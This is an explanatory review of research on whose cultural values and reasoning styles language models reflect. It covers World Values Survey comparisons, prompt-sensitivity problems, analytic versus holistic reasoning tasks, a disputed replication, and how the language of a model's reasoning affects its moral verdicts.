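Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT the questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and collected 1,000 answers to each, roughly the size of a national sample. They compared these with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, using the 262 variables that remained after data cleaning. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

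For 49 of the nations, the team had an index of cultural distance from the United States. GPT's resemblance to a nation fell as that distance grew (r = -.70). The resemblance rose with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, schooling and income (r = .85), with the logarithm of income per head (.85) and with the share of people online (.69). It therefore seems at least as closely related to a country's level of development as to its cultural nearness to the United States, though the two overlap too much to separate here. Internet use, the measure most directly related to who writes the web, has the weakest correlation of the three. This counts slightly against the view that authorship explains everything, though current internet use is a poor guide to who wrote the older text in a corpus.

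Readers who know only the abstract may misreport the main result. In the abstract, Atari and colleagues link the correlation of -.70 to GPT's performance on cognitive tasks, but in the body of the paper they calculate it from the survey answers, not from their separate tests of how GPT groups objects and describes the average person.

GPT's answers are closest overall to those from WEIRD countries, but "Western" is also an incomplete description of them. A principal components analysis identifies the few combinations of questions that account for most of the variation in the answers. On the first two, which account for 34.3% of the variation, GPT again fell near WEIRD countries. On the third and fourth, it was an outlier from the human populations.

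### Newer models and other surveys

Durmus and colleagues built another early dataset, GlobalOpinionQA (2023), from questions in the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls. They compared the probability that models gave each answer with the share of people in different countries who chose it. The dataset now matters mainly as a source of questions for later work, such as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025).

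Zhou and colleagues gave five models the World Values Survey and compared the full distribution of answers, not just the averages. They ranked countries by similarity to each model, ranked them again by each WEIRD trait (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They also used a majority vote of three language models to classify whether each answer violated a human rights document.

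| Model | Western | Rich | Democratic | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, ASEAN declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Of the five models, BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages, leans least towards Western countries. This fits the idea that the corpus matters, although the models also differ in size, age and post-training. The figures for wealth agree less well with the earlier study. In normally distributed data, a Kendall correlation of 0.17 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.26, far below the .85 that Atari and colleagues found for income. Comparing whole distributions instead of averages may account for some of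 the difference. Until the difference is explained, it would be unwise to say which WEIRD trait matters most.

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues report a trade-off: less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. But that gap exists only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models, had about the same rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the highest rate under the declaration of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM both agreed that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is. Some of the answers counted as violations were factual claims rather than value judgements. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

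The evidence for a trade-off across models is weak, but the underlying worry is still reasonable, because a model that reproduced the majority opinion in every country would reproduce some ugly ones. In the survey, 91% of New Zealanders but 23% of Tajikistanis said that a man is never justified in beating his wife.

Research on more recent models also finds an American lean, though an unusual one. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. Each model rated how appropriate the behaviour was on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5, with no society named. It also estimated the average rating people in each of 90 named societies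 would give.

When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. The average difference was only 0.11 to 0.20 points. The estimated profile of the United States ranked between 40th and 81st of 90 for closeness to the average of the other societies, so the match isn't explained by the models' estimates making the United States a typical country.

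Eriksson and colleagues found a looser resemblance when they compared the same default ratings with those of real people. Surveyed Americans ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. The models' defaults match their portrayal of Americans better than they match actual Americans. The exact ranks are somewhat uncertain because the human samples weren't nationally representative, and students made up 70% of the average sample.

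Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found something similar in JEV, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers instead of text. Without a persona, its answers to a 24-item values questionnaire were closer to those it gave as an American than as a Saudi, but differed from both. This study also compares a model with its own imitations of people.

The lean also appears within Europe. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. For each respondent and question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options and subtracted this from 1, so a score of 1 means complete agreement.

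Swedes had the highest average score and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.09. Scores also rose with education and income and were lower for religious people. Protestants scored 0.05 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The country gaps barely shrank when the team reweighted the national samples to have the same social makeup. However, all the prompts were in English, and under the mixture formula a prompt's language is itself a cue, so even a prompt that names no culture contains one.

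### How much depends on the way of asking

Survey prompts usually force a model to choose, which can make a weak or nonexistent preference look strong. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, had models complete a sentence about which option they would pick if they had to select one. Khan and colleagues re-examined a study in which models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. When they allowed indifference as an answer, the study's main findings didn't replicate.

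They also put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models of the time, reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, yet the answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That is a serious problem for any claim about how far a model is from a given country, but less so for claims about which questions a model answers high or low. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) found that shuffling the options noticeably shifted most models' scores on cultural values, but the patterns of scores before and after were highly correlated. Those models were older, but the distinction is useful here because Atari and colleagues' main measure is a correlation, which a uniform shift doesn't change.

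The way a study draws answers from a model also affects how closely they match people's answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small open models 143 items from the World Values Survey and calculated the average squared difference from human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between Western countries, this difference is 0.009 to 0.024, and the largest he reports between two countries is 0.069, for Germany and Iran. When Mistral, one of the four models, explained its reasoning before answering and Libovický sampled many replies, it differed from the American average by 0.022, about as much as another Western country does. When he used the same prompt but took only the most probable words, as with a temperature of zero, the difference was 0.188. A study that uses only the most probable reply can therefore make a model seem unlike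 the people of any country.

Libovický also tested whether a model's opinions correlate with one another as people's do. Someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society, for example, is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlations between all pairs of answers, across respondents for a country and across repeated runs for a model, and then measured how far apart these patterns were. Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The models were 1.17 to 2.13 from the American pattern, so even if a model's average answers are roughly American, its repeated runs don't resemble a sample of Americans.

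Refusals leave gaps in the data that are probably not random. In the European study, refusal rates ran from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. The remaining questions may understate how much models differ from people on the subjects that divide them most.

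A model can also avoid taking sides by choosing the middle of the scale, and this can give it a high alignment score with a diverse population. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 gets an average score of 0.76 under Wightman and colleagues' formula, while one that always answers 1 gets 0.60. The two models that tended towards the midpoint, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, had the highest overall scores, 0.745 and 0.708.

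Safety training, in which developers teach models to avoid harmful or one-sided statements, may lead models to favour the midpoint, but Wightman and colleagues didn't compare models before and after it. Atari and colleagues suspected that such training makes models less like people of any kind. Mistral Large also favours the midpoint, though it hardly ever refuses to answer, so caution about sensitive topics and a habit of neutral answers may have different causes.

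Another possible problem is that models may have been trained on the questionnaire itself. The World Values Survey has run for decades, and Wightman and colleagues think current models have very likely memorised its questions and published results. A model trained on text about the survey may answer differently from one trained only on what people write about God, work and divorce.

Finally, national averages can make people look more uniform than they are. In the European data, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how closely individuals matched a model. Fifteen social characteristics, such as age, income and religion, explained about as much on their own. Even with both included, at least 57% of the variation remained unexplained, so a model whose answers are closest to Sweden's average is still far from many Swedes.

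### Asking for advice instead of opinions

People are more likely to ask a chatbot what to do about a parent who disapproves of a marriage than to ask it to rate the importance of religion from 1 to 4. Some researchers therefore test models with concrete situations. There is good evidence from surveys of people that scenarios and abstract ratings measure different things. In a pilot survey for *LKValues* (2026), many Sri Lankans rated "political freedom" as not very important but endorsed it when a question described it in a scenario. The researchers concluded that respondents were unfamiliar with the term rather than opposed to the value.

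Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They asked over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in value questionnaires and then say which values should take priority in specific situations. The questionnaires predicted those priorities only weakly, and a community's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. People also reached similar answers from different values, so a model may give the locally popular advice for reasons that local people don't share. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared stated values with choices in realistic scenarios and found that the two corresponded weakly in both humans and models.

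Jeripity Venkata's *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) is the most direct test of advice. The study presented Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten dilemmas on behalf of users from ten countries. Subjects included arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage and challenging a manager. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the user's country, and the gap was largest for Nigeria. Japanese users were an exception, receiving more collectivist advice than survey answers from Japan would suggest. The dilemma about the manager was another exception, as the models tended to recommend caution.

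These numbers are less trustworthy than the idea behind the test. The two judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of .575. Most prompts named the user's country or were in its language, so few show which values a model expresses without a cultural cue. The benchmark also looks doubtful. The study lists survey question 45 as its measure of attitudes to divorce and question 75 as its measure of gender roles, but in the published seventh-wave questionnaire those questions are about respect for authority and confidence in universities. If the study used the data under those question numbers, it compared advice about marriage with unrelated opinions, and this alone could produce the Japanese exception.

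Question format also affects the results when models respond to scenarios. *STONIC* (2026) points out that the order of the options can affect a model's choice between two answers, while the result of a free-text answer depends on who scores it. Khan and colleagues tested models indirectly by having them choose between job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, and found that the models' preferences again shifted with how the question was asked.

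### What survives the objections

Models' default answers are generally closer to those of people in rich, highly developed and mostly Western countries than to those of people elsewhere. Researchers have found this with different surveys, different measures and models released several years apart. Unstable answers can't easily explain the pattern, because random variation from wording or option order would make a model resemble every nation less, but it wouldn't make resemblance fall steadily with cultural distance.

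A tendency to choose certain answers, such as the midpoint, could create a false pattern if people in some nations share it. Wightman and colleagues checked for this by measuring how extreme respondents' answers were. They concluded that extremeness doesn't explain their main results, though it may affect the figures for the two models that tend to choose answers near the midpoint.

More precise claims are less reliable. Whether one model is closer to Germany than another model is, or whether a model is as far from Americans as Iranians are, may depend on the prompt and the sampling method. The claim that "the model has American values" is also too strong, because GPT's answers were outliers in 2023 and the match with surveyed Americans was loose in 2026.

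A model's cultural lean on one topic also does not reliably predict its lean on another. When Khan and colleagues grouped models and countries by a few cultural dimensions at a time, the groupings were close to random and changed depending on which dimensions they included. They cite earlier work in which GPT models consistently favoured self-expression but varied considerably between secular and traditional values, and in which otherwise liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

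## Does a model reason in a Western way?

The surveys in the previous section measured opinions. People can reach the same opinion through different reasoning, so a model with roughly American opinions does not necessarily reason as Americans do.

Reasoning involves both competence, which is the ability to reach valid conclusions, and style, which is what someone notices, groups together and accepts as an explanation. Two people can agree that an argument is valid but disagree about whether that matters when its conclusion is absurd.

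AI systems no longer lack formal competence. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, with a computer-checkable version of the proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians accept the proof as technically correct but complain that its 166 pages have taught them very little, which shows that a valid argument can fail as an explanation even for experts.

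### Analytic and holistic thinking in people

Most research on reasoning styles uses the distinction between analytic and holistic thinking that Richard Nisbett, Kaiping Peng, Incheol Choi and Ara Norenzayan drew in *Culture and Systems of Thought* (2001). Analytic thinkers pick out an object, assign it to a category and explain what it does by its own traits. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole scene and explain events by relationships and circumstances. Nisbett and his colleagues argued that Westerners tend to think analytically and East Asians holistically, and traced the difference to the societies of ancient Greece and China.

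In an experiment from the same year, Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American students animated underwater scenes. The Japanese students said more about the background. They also had more trouble recognising a fish when it reappeared against a different background, a change that had little effect on the Americans. In 2002, Norenzayan and colleagues gave students problems in which formal logic conflicted with intuition. European Americans followed the logic more often than Chinese and Korean students did. The groups reasoned alike when logic and intuition agreed, so they differed in reasoning style rather than competence.

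Much of this work compared university students from a few places, and "East" and "West" are crude labels for these groups. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues found in 2014 that students from rice-growing parts of China thought more holistically than students from wheat-growing parts, and in 2015 that American liberals thought more analytically than American conservatives. Some eye-tracking studies did not find the expected difference in where Chinese and American viewers look.

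In 2010, Jinkyung Na and colleagues, including Nisbett, gave the same people ten measures of cognitive style and found almost no correlation between them. Someone who was holistic on one task was hardly more likely to be holistic on another. The label "holistic" describes a group's average better than it describes any one person, which makes it odd to look for in a single model.

Older research compared people by schooling rather than by East and West. In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what colour the bears there were. Many villagers who couldn't read declined to conclude that they were white. One man said he had only ever seen a black bear and that people like him didn't talk about what they hadn't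 seen. When Luria showed villagers a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which did not belong, many refused to remove the log, saying the tools were no use without wood. Villagers with even a little schooling, or with experience of running a collective farm, usually answered as Luria expected. He concluded that abstract thinking develops with new forms of social life.

Luria's groups differed in schooling, literacy and work, so he couldn't tell which of these mattered. The villagers also probably weren't failing at logic. Refusing to make claims about bears one has never seen is a sensible rule in a village, and the man who stated it was reasoning quite well from his own premise. The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner later found that when unschooled people accepted the premises of such puzzles, they mostly reasoned validly from them. Her colleague Michael Cole, in his foreword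 to the English edition of Luria's book, objected to reading differences between cultures as stages of development.

Scribner and Cole separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia, who have their own script. The Vai traditionally learned it from friends and relatives and used it for letters and records. Some also read Arabic for religious study, and some had learned English at school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole reported that schooling improved how people handled syllogisms and especially how they explained their answers. Literacy in Vai without schooling brought narrower gains, in tasks that resembled their uses of the script, such as giving clear instructions to someone who wasn't present. The anthropologist Jack Goody, who had argued that writing transforms thought, replied that it does so over generations,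 through a society's accumulated texts, and that tests of individual readers would miss this.

Schooled people wrote nearly all of the text that a language model learns from. A model's tendency to argue from stated premises could therefore come from textbooks and exam answers everywhere, including Chinese ones, rather than from Western texts in particular.

### Shampoo, hair and beard

Atari and colleagues, whose survey comparison placed GPT closest to WEIRD countries, also tested its style of reasoning with the triad task. In this task, the respondent is given three things and says which two are most closely related. Given shampoo, hair and beard, someone who pairs hair with beard is grouping by category, which counts as analytic, while someone who pairs hair with shampoo is grouping by use, which counts as holistic. Neither answer is wrong, so the task measures style and is affected very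 little by competence.

"Shampoo" and "hair" often occur in the same sentence, while "hair" and "beard" occur in the same kinds of sentence, since people grow, trim and comb both. A text predictor learns both patterns, so it isn't obvious in advance which one will determine its answer when it has to choose.

The team put 20 triads to GPT 1,100 times and compared its average with those of 31 human populations. GPT came closest to people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In all but one of the populations, people had taken the test on yourmorals.org, a research website whose visitors are probably more educated than most of their compatriots, so the comparison may understate how far GPT is from the rest of humanity. The exception was the Mapuche, an indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, whom researchers had interviewed individually using a similar version of the task. The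 1,100 runs establish GPT's average on these triads quite precisely, but they don't show how it would have answered 20 different ones.

Atari and colleagues also adapted a test of how people see themselves, in which respondents complete ten or twenty sentences beginning "I am". People who see themselves as more independent mention personal traits, while those who see themselves as more interdependent mention roles and ties to others. In 1997, Vaunne Ma and Thomas Schoeneman found that university students in Nairobi answered much as American students did, whereas Maasai and Samburu people in Kenya mostly named roles and group memberships. Education and city life, as well as nationality, seem to affect how people answer.

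GPT has no family or community of its own, so Atari and colleagues asked it to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence. They again collected 1,100 answers. GPT mostly gave personal characteristics and few of the kin relations and social roles that are common in answers from less WEIRD populations.

This result concerns how GPT describes people in general, not how it reasons. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the human respondents were describing themselves rather than an average person. A Maasai elder who describes himself as his father's son might describe a stranger quite differently. The scoring is debatable too. Atari and colleagues give "I am a football player" as an example of a personal characteristic, but it could also count as membership in a team. Even so, GPT described people in general the way Americans describe themselves.

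### The same questions in Chinese

Both of those tests were in English. According to the mixture formula, a prompt in Chinese should shift the weight towards people who write in Chinese, and if those people reason more holistically in their writing, the model should too. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported more holistic reasoning in response to Chinese prompts than to English ones.

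They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, collecting 100 answers in each language for every measure. Four tasks covered social orientation, or how far someone puts the group before the self. In three of them, the models rated statements, and MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives "I respect decisions made by my group" as an example. In the fourth, the models chose between pairs of circles with different amounts of overlap, which represented how close a person is to relatives or colleagues.

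*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes three more tasks, which covered cognitive style. In one, the models judged how much of a person's behaviour was due to personality and how much to the situation. Another used syllogisms such as this one, which is valid but has a false conclusion: all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and therefore cigarettes are healthy. The last asked how likely things were to change, for example whether two kindergarteners who fight might become lovers as adults.

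In Chinese, both models gave more interdependent answers than in English and chose circles with more overlap. They put more weight on situations, were more likely to reject the cigarette argument and gave higher probabilities of change. They more often gave a range of scores or said the answer depended on the circumstances. The effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. The language also affected advice. When asked in Chinese to choose an insurance slogan, GPT leaned towards one about the family's future, whereas in English it leaned towards one about the customer's own peace of mind.

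In 2004, Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Nisbett found that bilinguals from mainland China and Taiwan grouped words by relationship more when tested in Chinese than when tested in English. Even in English, they did so more than European Americans, because their upbringing influenced them in both languages. A model has no upbringing apart from its text, so we might expect language to matter more for a model than for a person.

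### A replication that found almost nothing

In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) doubted that these tendencies were stable. They objected that Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, with 4 to 12 items per task, and had not released the items or prompts. Many of the scales are public, so a model might have learned how people answer them.

When a scale has few items, a quirk in the translation of one can look like a general difference between languages. Suppose a scale has four statements, and something about the Chinese translation of one raises a model's rating by two points, which raises the average by half a point. If the model answers much the same way each time, a hundred runs will make that difference highly statistically significant, even though the other three statements show no difference. More runs give a better estimate of how the model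 answers those four statements, but no evidence about how it would answer a different one.

Sun and Wang therefore wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight models from 2025, four American and four Chinese, in both languages. They averaged the differences over all eight models.

| Task | Items | Scale | Average score in Chinese minus English | Models with a significant difference |
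|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a situation improve? | 60 | 0 to 1 | 0.005 | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| What caused someone's behaviour? | 30 stories, four ratings each | 1 to 7 | 0.023 | Qwen, GPT, ERNIE |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 30 | yes or no | 0.000 | none |
| How will a relationship develop? | 30 | 1 to 7 | -0.004 | Kimi, GPT |

None of the averages differs significantly from zero, but language affected individual models in different directions. In the second task, Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while GPT's and ERNIE's were each about 0.18 lower. Sun and Wang also repeated the task with overlapping circles, using four items, and only ERNIE's choices changed with the language. They concluded that the tendencies in the original study were artefacts of particular models and tasks.

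That goes further than their evidence supports, because the replication differs from the original in ways that would tend to hide an effect. The clearest example is the task about the causes of behaviour, where the prompts in both languages included an instruction to respond as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made GPT's English answers resemble its Chinese ones. Once a prompt names a culture, the language it is written in has little further effect, so both sides of the dispute should have expected no difference between the languages on this task.

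Other instructions pushed models in the same direction. The sample prompt tells them not to assume details such as a person's cultural background, and to give the neutral rating of 4 when a scenario gives too little information, but cultural tendencies consist largely of what people assume when information is missing. Models also had to justify each rating with details from the scenario, which may have made them answer more deliberately.

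Sun and Wang also set the temperature to zero, which hides small shifts. If a model assigns a rating of 5 a probability of 70% in English and 55% in Chinese, it will answer 5 in both. Sun and Wang report that Lu and colleagues used the same setting. If so, the setting can't explain why the results differ, but it makes the hundred answers per measure even weaker evidence, since most of them would be nearly identical.

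Some of the new tasks don't seem to measure what the old ones did. The 60 items in the first task are supposed to replace the three scales of social orientation, but the published example is about how likely two people in conflict are to get on better over time. That is a question about change, and an optimistic answer doesn't show whether someone puts the group before the self. In the syllogism task, reported accuracy was 40% on one type of item and 34% on another. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would average 50%, so the answer key or the scoring probably has a fault.

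*Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined the critique, saying that it did not fundamentally challenge the conclusions. This seems too dismissive. The objection about the number of items is sound, and even a flawed replication with eight models and 150 items should have found some trace of a large and general effect of language. The original effect may well be real for GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 on those questionnaires, but there is much less reason to expect it in other models or with other questions. Running the original items on current models would help to settle the matter, but Sun and Wang could not do this because they did not have the items.

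### ERNIE and GPT-4o compared

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, separated the effect of the prompt's language from that of the developer's country. Their team included Kaiping Peng, one of Nisbett's co-authors in 2001. They gave eight tasks to ERNIE 4.5 and GPT-4o in both languages, running each combination 100 times at a temperature of 1 so that the answers could vary. For two of the tasks, they used the companies' image generators, iRAG-1.0 and DALL-E 3.

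ERNIE was not consistently more holistic than GPT-4o, as would be expected if models inherited the reasoning style of their developers' country. It was clearly less holistic on the triad task, which Hu and colleagues scored as the number of pairings by relationship minus the number by category. GPT-4o averaged 8.10 and ERNIE 6.04. DALL-E 3 also drew landscapes with more objects and higher horizons, both typical of East Asian drawings, than iRAG-1.0 did. ERNIE did mention more objects when describing a picture, and it gave more weight to collective causes of behaviour. But it also gave slightly more weight to individual causes, which suggests a tendency to give high ratings more than a style of explanation.

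The language of the prompt shifted the two models' scores on the triads in opposite directions, so it made no difference to their average.

| Measure | ERNIE, Chinese | ERNIE, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | GPT-4o, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triads: relationship minus category | 5.30 | 6.78 | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| Objects mentioned in a scene | 11.56 | 13.06 | 8.57 | 8.75 |
| Weight on individual causes (1 to 7) | 4.66 | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.65 |

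GPT-4o grouped things more by relationship in Chinese, as bilingual people do and as Lu and colleagues would have predicted, while ERNIE grouped them less by relationship. On the causes of behaviour, ERNIE shifted in the same direction as people do, and GPT-4o didn't shift significantly. Hu and colleagues emphasise the reversals, but their results for GPT-4o on grouping and ERNIE on the causes of behaviour partly support Lu and colleagues.

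GPT-4o's triad scores also complicate the 2023 result. A score of 7.30 means that even in English it paired things by relationship more often than by category. Hu and colleagues used different triads and collected no human answers to them, so this doesn't prove that GPT's answers have become less like those of the Dutch and the Finns. It does show that calling GPT an analytic thinker based on the earlier 20 triads would be unwise.

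Four of the tasks concerned emotion. Earlier research had found that Americans tend to value excited happiness, while East Asians place more value on calm happiness. In one task, the image models drew themselves as a human who had achieved an important goal. DALL-E 3 produced 113 excited images and 2 calm ones, while iRAG-1.0 produced 79 and 41, a difference that matches the one found in people. The text models did not match it. When they rated how often they would ideally feel various emotions, ERNIE gave higher ratings than GPT-4o to both excited states (4.65 against 4.00) and calm ones (4.91 against 4.74). ERNIE also chose the bigger of two smiles as its ideal 78% of the time, against 60% for GPT-4o, although the bigger smile is the American preference. When the models described their ideal state in their own words, ERNIE used far more of both excited and calm language than GPT-4o.

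English prompts had an effect similar to ERNIE's. Compared with Chinese prompts, they raised ratings of excitement from 4.12 to 4.52, as one would expect from people, but they also raised ratings of calm, from 4.72 to 4.93. In English, ERNIE gave calm states a perfect 5 in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues think this is because post-training produces a relentlessly positive "service persona" that hides any cultural preference. They tested no model before post-training, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. When a model gives every pleasant emotion nearly full marks, we can't tell from the ratings which kind it prefers.

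The study tested only one text model from each country, so it can't separate the effect of ERNIE's Chinese origin from the effect of other features of ERNIE. It can show that a model's country is not enough to predict its style. Hu and colleagues argue that models' inconsistency across tasks sets them apart from people, and they propose calling it "machine culture". This inconsistency is weaker evidence than they suppose, because Na and colleagues found that individual people are inconsistent across such tasks too. A more telling difference is that the cultural pattern in people reappears when researchers average over many of them, while nobody has yet shown that this happens with models.

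Experiments with pictures are no more consistent. Hu and colleagues counted more objects in English descriptions than in Chinese ones, the opposite of the human pattern, although the count partly depends on how wordy a description is. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which adapted Masuda and Nisbett's experiment, found more holistic descriptions in Japanese than in English, especially for culturally specific images. It also found that model size affected the results.

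### The language of step-by-step reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that chain may be in a different language from the question. This could matter a good deal because, under the mixture formula, the text a model continues includes everything it has already written. If a short question in Chinese is followed by a thousand words of reasoning in English, the model's answer continues a mostly English text.

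Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, measured the influence of the language a dilemma is written in separately from that of the language a model reasons in. They collected 847 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 more from a Chinese test of moral judgement. Nine models judged every dilemma in English and in Chinese, and reasoned about each version in both languages.

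Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of cases in which a model condemns the narrator when the story is in language s and the reasoning is in language r. The effect of the reasoning language is the average change in Y when only r changes:

½ × ( |Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)| )

The effect of the story's language is calculated the same way, but with s changing and r fixed. Suppose a model condemns 40% of narrators in the English stories when it reasons in English and 33% when it reasons in Chinese. For the Chinese stories, the figures are 37% and 29%. The reasoning language then has an effect of 7.5 points, the average of 7 and 8, and the story language has an effect of 3.5 points, the average of 3 and 4.

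The real results were close to this, at 7.2 points for the language of reasoning and 3.5 for the language of the story. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. An analysis of the moral considerations found more weight on equality in the English verdict and more on loyalty in the Chinese one.

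The language of reasoning does change some conclusions, but the main experiment varied the model's assigned identity along with its language. To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers used instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". They ran a separate control for this problem, but the main figures still come from an instruction that combines the two. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the written reasoning is not a full record of how a model reaches its verdict.

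Reasoning in Chinese does not necessarily bring a model closer to Chinese judgements. Nearly all of the 13 models in the wider comparison were more lenient than people, whether everything was in English or everything was in Chinese. On average they condemned 40% of the Reddit narrators, compared with 54% for the forum's users, and 30% of the narrators in the Chinese dilemmas, compared with 50% in the human labels. This gap between models and people was larger than the effect of either language, and it tended to widen when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, because most models became even more lenient.

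People's moral judgements also depend on language. Several studies have found that bilinguals are often more willing to accept harm to one person to benefit more people when they judge a dilemma in a foreign language. That effect comes from using a language that isn't one's own, though, and it's unclear what would count as a foreign language for a model. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared the steps of models' moral reasoning across languages and found a broadly shared structure. References to fairness were most prominent in English. The weight given to loyalty, authority and sanctity varied more between languages, mainly towards the end of the reasoning. Studies of people don't clearly predict such differences.

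For other tasks, researchers can check whether changing the language improves the answers. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarises earlier findings that forcing a model to reason in the language of the question lowers its accuracy on hard reasoning problems but helps with culturally grounded ones. Accuracy falls most in languages with little training text, so the language that suits the subject may be one in which the model reasons badly.

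Moral questions, which depend on both, have given less encouraging results. In *MET* (2026), a small model's score on a test of moral reasoning fell by an average of 2.17 when it had to reason in users' native languages without further training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) tested a model on nearly 4,000 everyday moral scenarios from Japan after it had been trained to reason in Japanese about mathematics, code and logic. The researchers suspect that this narrow training made the model forget some of its social judgement, and reasoning in Japanese did not make up for that.

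In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried letting models choose which language to reason in. They first taught open models to reason in any of 30 languages, using translations of the models' own reasoning to avoid adding new knowledge. Then they had each model answer the same questions with English reasoning and with reasoning in another language, and trained it on whichever had produced the better answer. Even in school mathematics, there were problems that a small model solved only when it reasoned in a language other than English, between 3% and 9% of the total depending on the language.

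The benefits were generally larger for questions about culture. On a test of food customs, the score of the small model, which has 4 billion parameters, rose from 73.7% to 78.1%. Ye and colleagues argue that larger models lose most of the language gap in mathematics but still recall cultural facts better in the language of the culture concerned. Their main results suggest that this advantage may shrink too. On the food test, the gain from choosing a language fell from 4.4 points for the small model to 2.9 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 0.7 for the one with 32 billion, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. These tests also measure whether a model knows what people eat in a given region, and it could know that while reasoning in any style.

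## In whose emotional register does a model write?

Two people can reason the same way about a failed exam and still differ in what they feel, how much of it they show and to whom. Blevins and Tsai, in *Neural Evidence for Cultural Variation in Emotion*, review three kinds of difference between cultures: whether emotions centre on oneself or on other people, whether social norms favour expressing them or holding them back, and which emotions people ideally want to feel.

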